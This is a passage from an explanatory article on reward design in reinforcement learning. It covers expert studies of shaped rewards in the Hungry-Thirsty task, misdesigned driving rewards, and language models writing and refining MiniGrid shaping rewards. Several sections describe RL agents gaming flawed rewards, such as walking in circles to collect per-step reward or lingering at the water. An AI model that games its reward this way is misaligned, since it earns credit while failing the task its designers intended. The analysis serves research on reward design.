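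Another cause of the low correlations between discount factors is that changing γ can change the best policy. Agents trained on [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] went without hunger for about 50 steps per episode with γ = 0.99 but only 5 with γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.5, staying thirsty forever is worth −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1. Drinking and then walking three steps to the food is worth at most about −0.13, because the agent receives −0.1 on each step until it eats and discounts the later rewards heavily. The best policy is therefore never to drink, and the agents trained with γ = 0.5 may have learned to maximise their discounted reward. Knox recommends defining the task's discount factor separately from the learner's, which would keep the two causes apart.

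The learning rate and the choice of algorithm don't affect the best policy, so comparisons across them are better evidence of overfitting. Even in these comparisons, random variation between runs pulls the correlations towards zero, and averaging over ten runs doesn't remove all of that variation.

### What 30 experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with research or course experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. More than half were PhD students. Participants chose the four numbers, the algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. During training they saw separate plots of the task score and of the return from their own reward. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

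All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared its score with that of the best policy for the sparse reward. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 passed this comparison when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So more than half of the participants submitted a reward that favours the wrong behaviour on some of the boards it was meant for.

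To test for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. Of the 22 participants, 15 (68%) had tried a reward that beat the one they submitted by at least 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes with at least one algorithm. One had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but then submitted one that scored 1,031.

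The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. A difference of 20,000 points is only four steps without hunger per episode, and comparing several rewards with three algorithms gives many chances to exceed it. When the researchers averaged each reward's score over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had passed over a better one. Neither test shows overfitting as defined, because the definition requires the final choice to work better with the participant's own algorithm settings, which neither test used.

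### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

The invalid rewards often resulted from scoring states by how good they were, which participants did in 83% of the sessions. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty best, followed by being only hungry, only thirsty, and both, and wrote [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. This is a sensible ranking of single moments, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, which depends on how long it spends in each state.

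Suppose the food and the water are 9 steps apart on a 4×4 board, and the agent never gets thirsty on its way to the food. It spends 10 steps only hungry, earning 3, and then goes without hunger for 10 steps on average. It is thirsty only on the last of these, so they earn 9 − 0.35 = 8.65. It then spends 9 steps hungry and thirsty on the way back, losing 9. The whole trip earns 2.65 in 29 steps, or about 0.09 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking has a task score of zero but earns at least 0.18 per step, even if it is thirsty on one step in eleven.

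No ranking of the four states can prevent this, because many sets of reward values with the same ranking have different best policies. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up or that the time spent in a state matters. One of them pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, yet still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

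### Hints that become part of the task

In this example, drinking is a means to eating, but the agent is rewarded for it as if it were an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which confusing means with ends even slightly leads to very poor performance on the true reward. Knox makes the same point about shaping in general and advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them.

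*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) describes how a shaping reward can mislead its designer by speeding up learning while lowering the best performance an agent can reach. The designer sees the faster learning but may never discover the lost performance unless someone trains an agent on the unshaped reward for long enough. The corner bonuses on the 5×5 grid could have this effect, since they may help an agent find its way while making the detour the best policy.

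Of the 19 driving papers they surveyed, 13 shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They then compared the total reward for a car that crashes halfway through its trip with the total for a car that stays parked. If a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, the trip with the crash totals 3 and staying parked totals 0. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher total.

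One objection is that a realistic crash penalty would teach a beginner never to drive, much as a step cost can teach an agent that has not yet found the goal to enter the lava. Knox and co-workers reply that this is a learning problem, so shaping should address it. The designer can define the task with the full penalty but train with a smaller one at first and raise it as the agent improves.

They accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune a separate shaping reward, because it is part of the method for solving the task. A designer may also change the task reward after watching an agent, but only if the agent's behavior has changed the designer's view of what counts as good performance.

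### Language models as reward designers

Language models can also design dense rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks. Given a description of each task, the model wrote a short program that computed the reward from information such as the agent's position and what it was carrying. A PPO agent then trained on that reward for 3,000 episodes.

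In the one-attempt condition, the model wrote a single program. In the refinement condition, the agent first trained for 500 episodes. The model then received its program, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and wrote a new version. This cycle ran up to three times before the full training run. Wang and colleagues compared both conditions with the task reward alone and with rewards that people had written and tuned. The table gives the percentage of the last 100 episodes that succeeded, averaged over ten runs.

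| Task | No shaping | One attempt | After refinement | Human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MultiRoom | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
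| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Shaping helped most on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, where fetching a key and opening a door are obvious stages to reward. Longer training can't explain the gains, because agents without shaping reached only 4.7% and 12.9% on these tasks after 4,500 episodes. Agents without shaping did best on LavaGap and FourRooms. Their lead over the human-made reward is clear on FourRooms, but on LavaGap it is tiny compared with the variation between runs.

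A single attempt was unreliable. On DoorKey 8×8, the standard deviation of success rates between runs was 47 points, which means that many runs either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of the programs, using the same five random seeds for each. They estimate that the choice of program accounted for 96% of the variation in success (interval 66% to 100%), so retraining with a bad program would rarely have helped.

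One of the bad programs gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collecting a high reward, and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. This is another case of the lingering problem. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks forever and turns on every fourth step gets a discounted return of about 1.5, while entering the goal gives at most about 1. More training would not have fixed this, because the reward favoured walking in circles.

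In another DoorKey run, the first program gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. After 500 episodes, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The model replaced the reward for holding the key with one for getting further across the board, and success rose to 67%. The next version reached 78%. The final version rewarded only picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal, with a penalty for standing still too long, and success reached 99%. Some of that last improvement may come from the longer final run of 3,000 episodes.

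### How much the warnings helped

The main warning appeared when the average shaped return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This would flag the agent walking in circles, but it can also flag an agent that is learning well. Suppose an agent receives 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door. If it usually opens the door but seldom finds the goal, its return is about 1 and it triggers the warning, even though it has learned two of the three stages. The language model may then remove the bonuses that helped the agent learn those stages.

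When Wang and colleagues switched this warning off, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% on DoorKey 8×8. Each figure is an average of only three runs. Repeats of the standard procedure on KeyCorridor, each with three to five runs, averaged between 35% and 71%, so the change on that task could be chance, and the 86.7% in the main table may be too high. The clearest false alarms came from two simulated running tasks that have no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero, so the warning appeared in every round, and the model removed useful parts of the reward.

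The refinement prompt also included a fixed list of common mistakes, such as rewarding every step. When the model received only the success rate and the average reward, the agents reached 68.6% on DoorKey 8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no warnings, they reached 87.6% and 70.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from advice the model could have received before writing its first program.

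For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the model this kind of advice and a full description of the task's interface from the start. Each refinement and the single attempt it was compared with began from the same program. The table shows success rates in percent over ten pairs of runs.

| Model and task | One attempt | After refinement | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
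| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
| Opus 5, DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The test had little power, so this doesn't show that refinement is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten pairs and left the other six unchanged. With only four changes, the smallest p-value the test can give is 2/16 = 0.125, and the correction multiplies it by six, so the result could not have been significant even though all four changes were improvements.

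A simpler search did about as well as refinement. With Haiku 4.5, Wang and colleagues generated two programs, kept the better one, revised it twice without warnings and trained on the best version. The search used the same number of model calls and training episodes as refinement, and averaged 98.4% on DoorKey 8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both averages are higher than refinement's, but the differences could be due to chance.

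### Checks on a dense reward

These studies support scoring every agent by the task reward alone, without the shaping. The agent that walked in circles was doing well by the reward it was trained on. But a good task score on one board doesn't show that the designed reward will work on others. Most experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study submitted a reward that fails when the food and water are far apart, even though they could see the task score throughout. They trained each agent on a single random placement, and only a third of placements put the food and water in opposite corners. Scoring by the task reward also can't reveal a fault in the task reward itself, such as the one in Boat Race.

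Designers can check whether shaping helps by comparing the shaped agent with one trained on the sparse reward alone. Without that comparison, the language model's 23.3% on FourRooms would look like a success because it beats the human-made reward. Both agents need the same amount of training, counting the episodes spent testing earlier versions of the reward. The comparison is of little use when the sparse agent never learns, since almost any reward can beat zero, even one that makes the agent take a detour. If the sparse agent is still learning when training ends, the comparison can also hide that shaping limits the agent to a lower final performance.

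Retraining with other algorithms and seeds can expose an overfitted reward or a lucky run. This matters most when researchers use the reward to compare algorithms, because tuning a reward with one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage. A designer who needs just one working agent may not care. Retraining doesn't expose a reward that is wrong for every learner. With the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], better algorithms would fail more consistently because they would learn to stay at the water. For small boards, computing the best policy directly, as Booth and colleagues did, reveals this fault without training.

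Plotting shaped and true return separately, as Knox recommends, can give a false alarm. When shaped return rises but success stays flat, the agent may only have learned the early stages. A designer who plots the success rate instead of the true return will also miss an agent that circles until just before the time limit and then enters the goal.

A designer can also check a reward before training by comparing how it ranks whole episodes with how an expert ranks them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) define a score for this agreement. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs of episodes on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the episodes never end and those in each pair have the same distribution of starting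 states.

Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own metric, so it was more reliable than a person's judgement might be. The score also covers only behaviour in the sample, which is unlikely to include a loophole that nobody has thought of.

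A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used rankings by a person. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people. The designers who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.
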